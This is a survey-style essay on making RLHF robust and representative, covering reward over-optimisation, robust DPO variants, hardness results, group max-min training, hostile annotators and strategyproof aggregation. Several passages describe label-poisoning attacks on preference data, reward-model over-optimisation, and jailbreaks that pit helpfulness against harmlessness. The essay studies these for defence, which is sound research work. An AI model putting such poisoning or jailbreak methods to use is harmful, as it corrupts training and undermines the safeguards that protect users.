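Their explanation is that reward models pick up features, such as length, that correlate with good answers in the training data but don't make an answer good. Their remedy, InfoRM, scores each answer from a compressed description that keeps what predicts the preference and discards as much else as possible. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with and without the mislabelled data. On a set of prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer to the standard one's in 54.5% of cases and the standard policy's in 12.0%, and the rest were ties. Against a standard reward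 model with a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

InfoRM also did fairly well when the reinforcement learning stage used prompts from a different dataset. So one experimental setup covered new answers, corrupted labels and new prompts, but not a changed population, because one gold model supplied all the true preferences.

A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, suggests why reward models can do poorly on new prompts. Training widens the gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers but does little to make the reward depend on the prompt. A reward model may therefore learn that a polite, detailed answer is good whatever the question. The proposed method splits the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt, then uses the first part to prioritize training examples.

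In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) measured how several changes in the data affect ordinary DPO. They trained small models on preferences between short texts that express emotions, then checked how often each model ranked new pairs correctly. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 86.9% on familiar data, 83.2% with at most one word per prompt replaced by a synonym, and 81.8% with a different mix of topics and styles. It scored 82.6% when both changes were combined with a change in preferences. Llama-3.2-1B fell only from 88.8% on familiar data to 87.4% on the combined test.

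These drops are small, but the changes tested were also small. In the test of changed preferences, the true reward went from 20% anger and 80% fear to 80% anger and 20% fear. Qwen still ranked 82.9% of pairs correctly, so anger and fear can't have given opposite rankings very often. The result doesn't show how well a model would do with people who wanted the opposite.

### When the labels mislead on a few contexts

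Gaikwad studies bad labels concentrated on a small part of the problem. A share α of contexts is "hard", and the rest are "easy". Labels on easy contexts are coin tosses, while those on hard contexts are slightly informative, with a bias of ε away from 50–50. Two possible worlds differ only in which answers are better on the hard contexts. The learner has to work out which world it is in, and a wrong guess reduces the policy's value by γ.

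After n rounds of feedback, Gaikwad's lower bound on the expected loss for the less favourable world is

loss ≥ (γ / 4) × e^(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

For small ε, κ is about 8ε². A label on an easy context gives no information about the world, so n rounds provide only about n × α useful labels, each carrying a little information.

Gaikwad compares this with a learner who has a calibration oracle, a device that flags the hard contexts. That learner draws contexts until the oracle flags one, asks for a label on it, and finally goes with the majority of the labels. To get the expected loss down to η, it needs at most

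(1 / (2αε²)) × ln(γ/η)

draws on average. If the oracle misses half of the hard contexts, the number of draws doubles.

If 1% of contexts are hard, ε is 0.1 and the target loss is 1% of γ, the lower bound requires at least about 4,000 rounds, and the method with the oracle takes about 23,000 draws. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), so neither grows exponentially, and the bounds show no gap between learners with and without an oracle. The exponential in the lower bound is favorable because it allows the loss to shrink exponentially as feedback accumulates.

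The oracle can still reduce the number of labels needed, since the learner uses labels for only about 230 of the 23,000 contexts drawn. But the lower-bound proof can't show that a learner without the oracle does worse, because the hard contexts are the same in both worlds and the proof covers every learner that is given them in advance.

A more serious problem is that labels on a hard context have the same distribution in both worlds, so no amount of feedback can separate the worlds, and the oracle's majority vote doesn't help either. According to the definition, a label favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but the better answer also switches between the worlds. Suppose ε is 0.1 and answer A is better in the first world, so annotators there choose A with probability 0.6. In the second world B is better and annotators choose it with probability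 0.4, so they again choose A with probability 0.6.

If labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in both worlds, the bounds make sense, but the labels are merely noisy and a polynomial number of them is enough. If the labels mislead in one of the worlds, the developer lacks information that more labels of the same kind and more computation can't supply. The developer then needs outside evidence about the direction of the bias, such as a few contexts where experts have checked the answers.

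### Replacing the average with a maximum

Ordinary training chooses the policy with the lowest average loss on the data. Distributionally robust training chooses the policy whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set:

ordinary: minimise the average loss under P

robust: minimise the largest average loss under any Q in the ambiguity set

Here P is the distribution of the training data. If the distribution in use lies in the set, the robust loss is an upper bound on the loss that users will see. A larger set protects against more changes but may lower the policy's quality on the data the developer has.

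An ambiguity set can contain infinitely many distributions and still be easy to search. One example is the set of distributions in which no comparison is more than k times as common as in training. The worst of these puts all its weight on the fraction 1/k of comparisons with the highest loss, which a computer can find by sorting the losses. If the loss is 0.1 on 95% of comparisons and 2.1 on the other 5%, the average loss is 0.2. With k = 10, the worst tenth of the comparisons contains equal parts of both kinds, so the robust loss is 1.1. With k = 20, it is 2.1.

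Corrupted labels can be just as simple. Jian and Yang allow the adversary to flip each label with a probability of up to ρ. If the model scores the preferred answer higher by a margin M, flipping that label raises the loss by exactly M. The worst-case loss is therefore

ordinary loss + ρ × M if M is positive, and the ordinary loss otherwise

For M = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.33. A thousand labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of flips, but the formula needs only one small calculation per label. If the adversary instead had a total budget of 100 flips, flipping the 100 labels with the largest margins would raise a fixed policy's loss the most, and sorting would find them.

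### When the worst case is hard to compute

Decisions made over several steps can be much harder. The standard model for these is a Markov decision process. In each state the decision-maker picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. In the robust version, the decision-maker knows only that these transition probabilities lie in an ambiguity set.

Most of the tractable cases depend on a condition called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two forms. A set is s-rectangular if an adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state separately, and sa-rectangular if the adversary can do so for each state-action pair. Under either condition, a computer can find the worst case one state at a time, update its estimate of each state's value, and repeat until the estimates settle.

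Without rectangularity, finding the worst case can be infeasible even for a single fixed policy. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) cites a 2013 proof by Wiesemann and colleagues that this is NP-hard for general sets. The best policy may also have to randomise and depend on the entire history. Finding it remains hard in general even when the adversary is restricted to convex sets, which often make optimisation easy. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this problem as strongly NP-hard.

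The problem is hard because changes interact. If the adversary has a single budget for all states, the damage from a late change depends on whether earlier changes make the decision-maker reach that point, so the adversary has to consider combinations of changes.

Rectangularity avoids this by assuming a more powerful adversary. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that rectangular conditions guarantee tractability but have a reputation for being too conservative. An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows why. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and action 2 has the two probabilities reversed. Suppose p is unknown but the same for both actions. A decision-maker who picks an action by tossing a coin then reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. The set of possible transition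 probabilities is s-rectangular because the uncertainty concerns only one state. Widening the set to make it sa-rectangular lets the adversary choose p separately for each action and make both always lead to the bad state, so no policy can guarantee any chance of reaching the good one.

The hardness result for uncertain transitions doesn't apply directly to RLHF when a language model writes a single reply, because the "state" is the text so far and adding a word leads to a known new state. The uncertainty in that case concerns prompts, rewards and labels. The result matters more for a long conversation, or for an agent that uses software tools, where the next state is uncertain.

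### Few examples, much computation

The strongest theoretical support for a conflict between robustness and tractability comes from work on classifiers. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) considers four explanations for why tiny changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

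Here, a robust classifier must correctly label an example and every point within a distance ε of it. The loss on an example is 1 if the classifier mislabels any point in that neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise. The overall measure is the average of this loss over examples, so the guarantee is worst-case over perturbations and average-case over examples.

The paper first gives evidence against the explanation based on data. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, that logarithm is about 693. The learner keeps the candidate with the lowest robust loss on the examples, because every bad candidate is very likely to fail on some of them. But trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one would take impossibly long.

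To show that computation can be a real barrier, Bubeck and colleagues construct a task with three properties:

- A simple linear rule classifies ordinary examples well, and an algorithm can learn it quickly.
- A polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that withstands large perturbations.
- Any algorithm that relies on statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to find a classifier that withstands even small perturbations.

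A statistical query is a request for the average of some quantity over all the data, not for individual examples. Many standard methods work this way, including the stochastic gradient descent that trains neural networks. The construction hides the robust difference between the classes in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space and matches many of the averages that an algorithm might use to find those directions.

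This is exponential growth of the kind that Sahoo and colleagues describe, and it is in computation rather than in the number of labels. It arises with a single labelling rule that nobody disputes, so it is evidence that robustness conflicts with tractability even when representativeness is not at issue.

However, the result is about a task designed to be hard, and it doesn't show that language models face a similar one. Bubeck and colleagues also note that some methods, such as comparing an example with its nearest neighbours, don't rely on statistical queries. They believe their task is hard for those methods too but can't prove it.

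Limits on computation can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task in which an attacker with unlimited computing power can always find a harmful perturbation, but a polynomial-time attacker would have to break standard cryptographic assumptions to do so. If those assumptions hold, the classifier is robust to polynomial-time attackers even though harmful perturbations exist. The task is again a constructed one, and no comparable guarantee exists for language models.

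### Guarding against three changes at once

Jian and Yang's method, tri-level robust DPO (TPO), is an attempt to keep robust training affordable. Its ambiguity set has three parts, each with its own limit:

- The weights of the groups in the data can change by a limited total amount.
- Each group's prompts can move a limited distance in the model's embedding space, where a list of numbers represents each word.
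- Each label can flip with a limited probability.

The set is rectangular within each group, so the adversary chooses the worst labels and worst prompts separately. Each training step nudges the prompt embeddings in the direction that increases the loss, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, and then updates the policy to reduce the reweighted loss.

The label part has the side effect of limiting confidence. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected answers. With the extra term, the best margin is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. For ρ = 0.4 it is 0.41, the same margin that Bradley-Terry training would learn if 40% of people preferred the other answer. Once ρ reaches 0.5, the best margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the labels.

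The extra computation was modest. On two H100 processors, group weighting added about 3.5 minutes to DPO's training time for Llama-3.2-1B. Adding the prompt perturbations brought the total overhead to 13.8 minutes, and adding the label term brought it to 14.9. The prompt perturbations take the most time because one must be calculated for each example.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four tests: changed groups, changed prompts, changed preferences, and all three together.

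| Model | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.6% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.1% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.6% | 88.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0% | 89.2% | 81.6% | 86.3% |

The gains are consistent, though the worst-group gain with Llama-3.2-1B is smaller than the variation between training runs. The "groups" are six clusters of similar texts that an algorithm found, so the worst-group figures don't measure outcomes for groups of people.

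The tests don't check the guarantee either. The six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data but were equally common in the test. That change moves about 32% of the total weight, and the largest limit Jian and Yang tried was 20%, so it falls outside the ambiguity set. The worst-case theory therefore doesn't explain why TPO still did better.

Something similar is true of the poisoning experiments, in which Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels. When the labels were flipped at random, a method designed for random flips did best. When an attacker chose to flip the pairs with the largest margins, TPO did best at the higher rates. But the theory allows every label a small chance of being wrong, while this attacker makes some labels certain to be wrong and leaves the rest unchanged.

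TPO also uses approximations to stay fast. In the tests on changed data, it searched for the worst prompt with a single step of gradient ascent, which may stop well short of the maximum. The search also takes place in embedding space, where a nearby point may not correspond to any real wording and a rephrased question may lie far away. Jian and Yang acknowledge the second limitation.

They do prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the learned parameters approach the ideal ones as data accumulates. Convergence is polynomial but slow, because the error shrinks with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data from that group.

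### Uncertainty about who would win

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Nash learning method described earlier, which treats the estimated win rates between answers as exact. If A's estimated win rate against B is 52%, sampling error or a few new annotators could reverse the result.

The ambiguity set contains every table of win rates within a total KL distance ρ of the estimated table. Reducing a 54–46 lead to a tie takes a KL distance of about 0.003, and reducing a 75–25 lead to a tie takes about 0.14. An adversary can use all of ρ on one pair or spread it across several, so the set is not rectangular across pairs. The goal is to find the policy with the highest win rate when the adversary chooses both the table and the rival policy.

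Ahmed and colleagues explain that the problem is hard because, once the adversary has picked the best rival for each table, the remaining task is to minimise a concave function over a convex set. A concave function is shaped like a dome, so its lowest point lies on the edge of the set, where there may be a huge number of places to look. Problems of this class are NP-hard in general.

But this problem may be easier than the class it belongs to. The curvature comes from a KL penalty on the rival. Without that penalty, the adversary's best rival always gives the same answer. A developer could check each of the m possible answers, and finding the worst table for each one is an easy convex problem, so the shared budget alone doesn't make the worst case intractable.

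The proposed algorithm replaces the strict limit on moving away from the estimated table with a penalty. It updates the main policy, the rival, the table and the penalty's weight together. Each update uses the latest gradient with a correction based on the previous one, which keeps the updates from cycling. With m possible answers, each step takes on the order of m² operations.

The worst-case bound on the number of steps is less reassuring. It contains a factor of e^(1/τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty, like β in RLHF. At τ = 0.05, the value in the first experiment, that factor is about 485 million. The guarantee also allows an error of at least ρ/(4τ) unless a further condition holds. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, ρ/(4τ) is 1, the entire range of a win rate.

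The method does much better in practice than it is guaranteed to. The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three answers each, whose preferences formed a cycle with one slim lead. A variant that solved the adversary's problem exactly improved the worst-case value on every prompt when training and testing used the same ρ. The average gains were 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for ρ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which closed at least 91% of the distance to the best possible value. However, policies trained for a large change did worse than ordinary Nash learning when the real change was small.

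The second experiment simulated three groups of annotators, who liked detailed, concise or balanced continuations of film reviews, and varied the mix of groups. In all 25 combinations of training and test settings, the robust policy beat the ordinary one in at least 76% of the mixes sampled, though this percentage doesn't measure how large its advantage was. Training against larger changes didn't help, even when the test mixes were far from the original.

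A table of all possible free-form summaries would be impossibly large, so Ahmed and colleagues used a sampled version that trains a second language model as the rival. Three outside language models judged the results on 1,000 prompts. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six configurations and 49% in the sixth. Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

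### Which claims of intractability survive

Average-case robustness is tractable because the number of tests it requires doesn't depend on the number of contexts. Several worst-case guarantees are tractable too. For a fixed policy, a computer can quickly find the worst reweighting of the data or the worst set of flipped labels, despite the enormous number of possibilities.

Worst-case robustness can be intractable in three ways, each under certain conditions. Ruling out every failure by testing takes exponentially many checks if the contexts share no structure. Finding a robust classifier can take exponential computation for algorithms that rely on statistical queries, at least on tasks built to be hard. In decisions with several steps, computing the worst case is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets, though a developer can avoid this by using a rectangular set, which is more pessimistic.

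The guarantees that contain e^(R/β) or e^(1/τ) are weaker evidence of a limit, because they show only that current proofs become useless when the KL penalty is small, not that every method must fail there. Researchers removed an earlier factor that was exponential in the range of rewards by choosing their comparisons differently.

In these cases, the difficulty comes from the number of contexts, the dimension of the data, the interaction between steps or optimisation pressure, and the number of people or groups never appears in the exponent.

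## When diversity and robustness conflict, and when they coincide

Serving a diverse population by protecting small groups can make a model more robust to a change in who uses it. But it can also make the model easier to manipulate, because it gives more influence to anyone who can pose as a small group.

### The worst-off group and the worst mix

Suppose a trained policy is worth V₁, V₂, …, V_G to G groups, and nobody knows what share of future users each group will make up. Call the shares w₁, …, w_G, which add up to 1. The average value across users then satisfies

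w₁V₁ + … + w_GV_G ≥ (w₁ + … + w_G) × min(V₁, …, V_G) = min(V₁, …, V_G)

and it equals that minimum when every user belongs to the worst-off group. So the policy that is best for the worst-off group is also the policy that is best under the worst possible mix of groups. A developer who trains with a max-min objective gets robustness to changed proportions at no extra cost, and the reverse is also true.

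Suppose the first group in the three-answer population shrinks from 60% to 40% of users. The average value of always giving answer A falls from 0.60 to 0.40, while the average value of always giving B falls only from 0.76 to 0.74. B stays the best answer on average as long as the first group makes up between 27% and 78% of users.

Pooled RLHF does badly on both diversity and robustness. It ranks answers by their Borda count, so A wins if the first group makes up 51% of the population, C wins if it makes up 49%, and B never wins outright. A tiny change in who labels the data can therefore reverse the whole ranking.

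The equivalence covers only changes in the groups' shares. If people within a group change their minds, or a group appears that nobody measured, the max-min policy has no guarantee. Developers can also prepare for a narrower range of shares. If the first group's share will stay between 50% and 70%, the worst case is 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B.

Guarding against every mix of groups doesn't always help a minority, either. In the earlier college-advice example, adding information about the Pell Grant lowers the reply's value to high-income students by 0.05 and raises it for low-income students by 0.9. If the developer measures each group's gain from the addition, the worst mix consists entirely of high-income students, and max-min leaves the information out. Suppose the developer instead measures the reply's total value to each group, which without the information is 0.9 for high-income students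 and 0.1 for low-income students. Adding the information changes these values to 0.85 and 1.0, so max-min includes it. The outcome depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's scale, and pairwise choices don't determine that.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF fits a reward model for each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursue a similar goal with DPO instead. (Their method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials.) They assume that the developer knows which group made each comparison, and they add a description of the group to the prompt. Every group starts with a weight, and each training step does the following:

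1. Draw a comparison at random and calculate its DPO loss.
2. Multiply the weight of that comparison's group by e^(step size × loss × N/N_g), where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight and to N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for the algorithm drawing fewer comparisons from smaller groups. Suppose two equally large groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, one update for each group changes the weights to about 38% and 62%.

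Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex in the trained parameters, the worst group's expected loss approaches its lowest possible value, and halving the remaining gap takes four times as many training steps. This condition holds when developers train only a model's last layer. In such cases, robustness to changes in group proportions is tractable once the groups are known.

Tests of the method used a survey dataset with 2,554 multiple-choice questions and answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the country's most popular option was the preferred answer, and a random other option was the rejected one. The model was Gemma-2B, a small language model, trained with a squared-loss variant of the method. Averaged over five runs, this variant had lower loss and higher accuracy than the ordinary version for the country where the model did worst, and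 it narrowed the differences between countries.

The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries on which the model was least accurate at the start. These were Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Both are among the three countries with the most data, so a shortage of data would not explain the poor results. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the poor results to the underlying model.

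Because the prompt identifies the country, the policy can learn a different answer for each country. The experiment therefore tests whether training neglects countries whose preferences are harder to learn, and has little bearing on whether one answer can satisfy countries that disagree. It also replaces each country's range of opinion with its most popular answer, which removes minority opinions within the country.

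The group with the highest loss may not be the worst served. If a group's members choose at random, its average loss is at least 0.69 whatever the policy does. The algorithm will keep shifting weight towards that group, even though the policy can learn nothing from it.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce average performance, and that it has little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. In an independent test, Jian and Yang found only small gains from a version of their own method that guards against changed group proportions alone and has Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. After such a change, this version raised the worst group's accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and left it at 83.4% on Llama-3.2-1B. Jian and Yang's full method, which also guards against changed prompts and flipped labels, reached 81.7%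 on Qwen.

### Choosing answers that people agree on

A developer can also guard against a changed mix without retraining the model. In the method of Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, the model generates several candidate answers to a prompt, several people rate each one, and the system returns the candidate with the highest value of

V = −(1/b) × ln(average of e^(−b × rating))

The number b sets how strongly the rule penalises disagreement. If everyone gives the same rating, V equals that rating. Otherwise V is lower than the average rating, and for small b the difference is about b/2 times the variance of the ratings.

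Zou and colleagues prove that this penalty is the same as a robust objective. V equals the lowest value an adversary can reach by changing the mix of raters, when each unit of KL distance from the mix in the data adds 1/b to that value. The next table applies this rule to the three-answer population.

| Answer | Average | V with b = 1 | V with b = 5 | Value to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
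| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |

With b = 1, the adversary's best move against A is to cut the first group's share from 60% to 36%. As b grows, V approaches the value to the worst-off group, so the formula covers the range between the mean and max-min. It can be computed without recording each rater's group. Other measures of distance change the form of the penalty. For a chi-squared distance and a small enough ambiguity set, the worst case is the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

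Zou and colleagues tested several versions of the rule on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. One group of raters provided the scores used to select answers, and another judged the results. The version in the table first finds the candidates whose V is close to the highest, then returns the one on which raters disagree least.

| Prompts | Selection rule | Average score | Spread between raters | Score on the worst 10% of prompts |
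|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest estimated average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| 20% with most disagreement | Highest estimated average | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| 20% with most disagreement | DARC | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The gain was 1.04 points on the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and 0.13 points on the fifth with the least, where four out of five comparisons were ties.

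The higher average score is surprising, because no rule can achieve a higher average than choosing the answer with the highest true average. So the baseline must have estimated the averages inaccurately. Zou and colleagues show that an answer's average is harder to estimate when raters disagree about the answer, so part of the gain may come from avoiding answers with unreliable scores.

Collecting several human ratings for every candidate would be far too expensive in ordinary use. Zou and colleagues instead measure how much a reward model's score changes when they reword an answer without changing its content. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for length and average reward. Of the 100 prompts it ranked as most disputed, 64 were also among the 100 that people disagreed about most, compared with 20 expected by chance. Zou and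 colleagues describe it as a way to screen prompts, not as a calibrated estimate of disagreement.

Penalising disagreement can also hurt a minority with a strong need. With b = 5, the rule would omit the Pell Grant information because adding it has a value of −0.006 compared with omitting it, even though adding it raises average value by 0.14.

### Hidden disagreement as a safety warning

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a case where modelling disagreement made a system safer. They trained the reward model described earlier, which learns a spread of possible scores for each answer, on the mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

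Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. An unsafe answer may then score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model averages these scores, which hides the disagreement. When Siththaranjan and colleagues penalised answers with a wide spread of scores, the reward model preferred the unsafe answer much less often.

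The disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, not from groups of people with different values. The result also concerns the reward model's preferences, which are only one influence on a finished chatbot.

### Dissent and sabotage can produce the same labels

All of these methods assume that annotators are honest. Suppose a developer finds that 60% of accounts rank the three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. The same data could come from a divided population, or from one in which every honest person shares the first ranking and a coordinated group controls the remaining accounts and reverses every label.

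A filter that removes accounts which usually disagree with the majority would leave a unanimous dataset, and the policy would learn to give A.

| Developer's choice | If the 40% are honest | If the 40% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their labels and give B | Worth 0.8 to the larger group and 0.7 to the smaller | Worth 0.8 to honest users, who could have had 1.0 |
| Filter them out and give A | Worth 1.0 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller | Worth 1.0 to honest users |

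If the developer chooses wrongly, an honest minority loses 0.7 in one case and every honest user loses 0.2 in the other. The developer couldn't find out which case applies by collecting more labels from the same accounts. Repeated labels help detect careless annotators, whose choices are inconsistent, but a coordinated group can be just as consistent as a real minority.

The danger also depends on which definition of representativeness the developer uses. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a hostile 1% of accounts can change any answer's average by at most 0.01. Under max-min, the same accounts can do far more damage if the developer counts them as a separate group. Suppose all honest users value A at 1 and C at 0, while the hostile group claims to value A at 0 and C at 1. The max-min policy then gives A and C half the time each, so honest users get an average value of 0.5 instead of 1.

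Max-min ignores the groups' sizes, which makes it robust to changes in them but also means a tiny hostile group can have a large influence. A developer can compromise by limiting how much extra weight a group may get. If no group can count for more than five times its share, the hostile 1% gets at most 5% of the weight, and the best policy gives A every time. The limit also holds an honest group of 1% to at most 5% of the weight.

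### Defences that reduce confidence

Some defences against bad labels remove dissent, but the label term in Jian and Yang's method lowers the policy's confidence instead. It allows each label to be flipped with a probability of up to ρ.

Working through their loss for two answers shows that if a share p of people prefers the first, the policy learns as if that share were the larger of p × (1 − ρ) and one half. With ρ = 0.1, it learns a 60–40 split as 54–46. If β = 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy then gives the majority's answer 83% of the time, compared with 98% under ordinary training. At this split, once ρ reaches one sixth, the policy gives both answers equally often.

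In this case, a defence against corrupted labels also protects an honest minority from preference collapse. It preserves near-consensus too, since with ρ = 0.1 the policy learns a 95–5 split as 85.5–14.5 and still almost always gives the majority's answer when β is 0.1. If the 40% are hostile, however, the defence gives them more influence than ordinary training would.

Reduced confidence doesn't undo the damage from bad labels. When Jian and Yang reversed a growing share of the training labels, every method they tested lost accuracy. Mislabelled comparisons also made over-optimisation worse in Miao and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. Neither experiment included honest minorities, so neither measured how well a defence can distinguish them from attackers.

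### Error that no filter can remove

Honest disagreement limits what any defence against hostile annotators can do. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the honest population's average for some quantity, such as how much more people value one answer than another. Up to a fraction α of annotators may be hostile, and the honest values have a standard deviation of at most σ.

In one possible world, everyone is honest, a share α has the value D and the rest have the value 0, so the true average is αD. In another, all honest people have the value 0 and a hostile share α reports D. Both worlds produce the same data, so any estimate misses the true average by at least αD/2 in one of them. Choosing D to make the standard deviation in the first world equal to σ gives

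error ≥ (σ/2) × √(α / (1 − α))

The unavoidable error is 0.05σ if 1% of annotators may be hostile, and 0.17σ if 10% may be. More labels or computation can't reduce it, since the data are the same in both worlds. If all honest people agree exactly, σ is zero and the unavoidable error is zero too, because the developer can trust the majority. The same problem arises when many computers train a model together and some may send false updates, which computer scientists call Byzantine failures.

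The bound carries over to RLHF only in part, because it allows hostile annotators to report extreme values. In an ordinary comparison, each annotator can only pick one answer or the other. Hostile annotators could all have voted for an answer or all against it, so the developer may misjudge the honest win rate by

α / (2 × (1 − α))

This is about half a percentage point for α = 1% and 5.6 points for α = 10%, so a small hostile group does limited damage to a single comparison.

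Training can magnify that damage when opinion is closely divided. Suppose honest people prefer the first of two answers by 52% to 48%, and hostile accounts that always choose the second make up 5% of annotators. The first answer's share in the data falls to 49.4%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the first answer 44% of the time, compared with 69% without the hostile accounts. The same accounts would have almost no effect on a question where 90% of honest people agree.

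The share α also has to be small on every topic, not only in the dataset as a whole. If annotators choose their own prompts, a group that supplies 1% of all labels could supply half the labels on a rare topic. A developer can prevent this by assigning prompts at random.

### One annotator who exaggerates

Annotators can also distort a policy without wanting to damage it, by trying to get answers they like. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward for each of k annotators and then combine the rewards. In the paper, a method is strategyproof if honest labelling is each annotator's best strategy, whatever the others do.

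In one example, two annotators judge answers by two features. The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second values only the second. Answer P has 0.5 of each feature, while answer Q has 0.75 of the first and none of the second.

If both annotators are honest, P has a total value of 1.0 and Q has 0.75, so a method that maximises total value chooses P. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the apparent total for P falls to 0.5 and the method chooses Q. The first annotator then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing. A slightly different example shows that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated in the same way.

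The damage can be much larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where every annotator but one values only the first feature. The remaining annotator gains very slightly from an answer that contains almost none of what the others want, but a lot of a third feature that nobody values. By pretending to care strongly about the third feature, this annotator makes the method choose that answer, which loses nearly all the achievable value.

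This result depends on how strong the example makes each preference. The honest annotators' preferences are so weak that together they only equal the strongest preference one person may report. If every annotator's preferences had the same total strength, one person couldn't outweigh many in this way. Ordinary pooled RLHF also limits exaggeration because each label counts once. The result therefore shows a risk in methods that try to measure how strongly each person feels, as some notions of representation require.

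### Why honesty can be expensive

Making a method strategyproof can also lower the average value it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. For 40 annotators, that is 2.5%.

The proof turns RLHF into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to this theorem, if at least three options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards a dishonest vote is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Suppose the dictator values their favourite at 1 and their second choice at 0.99, while everyone else values those options at 0 and 1, respectively. With 40 voters, the dictator's favourite has an average value of 0.025, and their second choice has an average of almost 1.

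Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a randomised strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of 40 people has a different favourite worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all value the same compromise at 0.99. If the method picks a person at random and follows their choice, the compromise never wins and everyone gets 0.025 on average.

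The bound describes the worst-case population, and the loss under ordinary disagreement may be much smaller. In the three-answer example, a random dictator picks A 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average value of 0.52, which is 68% of the 0.76 available from B. In both cases, value is lost because a random dictator never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

### What a median can recover

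Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by adding assumptions. Their method fits a reward for each annotator as a set of feature weights and finds the range of weights consistent with that person's labels. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

A median is hard to manipulate. If five annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last annotator reports 100 instead of 5, the average rises to 22 and the median stays at 3.

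The most restrictive assumption is that a policy can vary each feature independently. Each feature then becomes a separate decision, and an annotator can't trade influence over one feature for influence over another. Real answers often break this assumption, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The method also requires rewards to be linear in features the developer already knows, and each annotator's comparisons to cover the whole range of policies the method might choose.

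Under these conditions, dishonest labelling gains an annotator at most an amount proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features, the policy's shortfall in average value is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

This bound is polynomial but can still be impractical. With ten features, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 1,000 annotators, and reducing the second to 0.1 then takes a billion comparisons from each of them. As an upper bound it may be far too pessimistic, but it gives no useful guarantee to a developer with a realistic budget.

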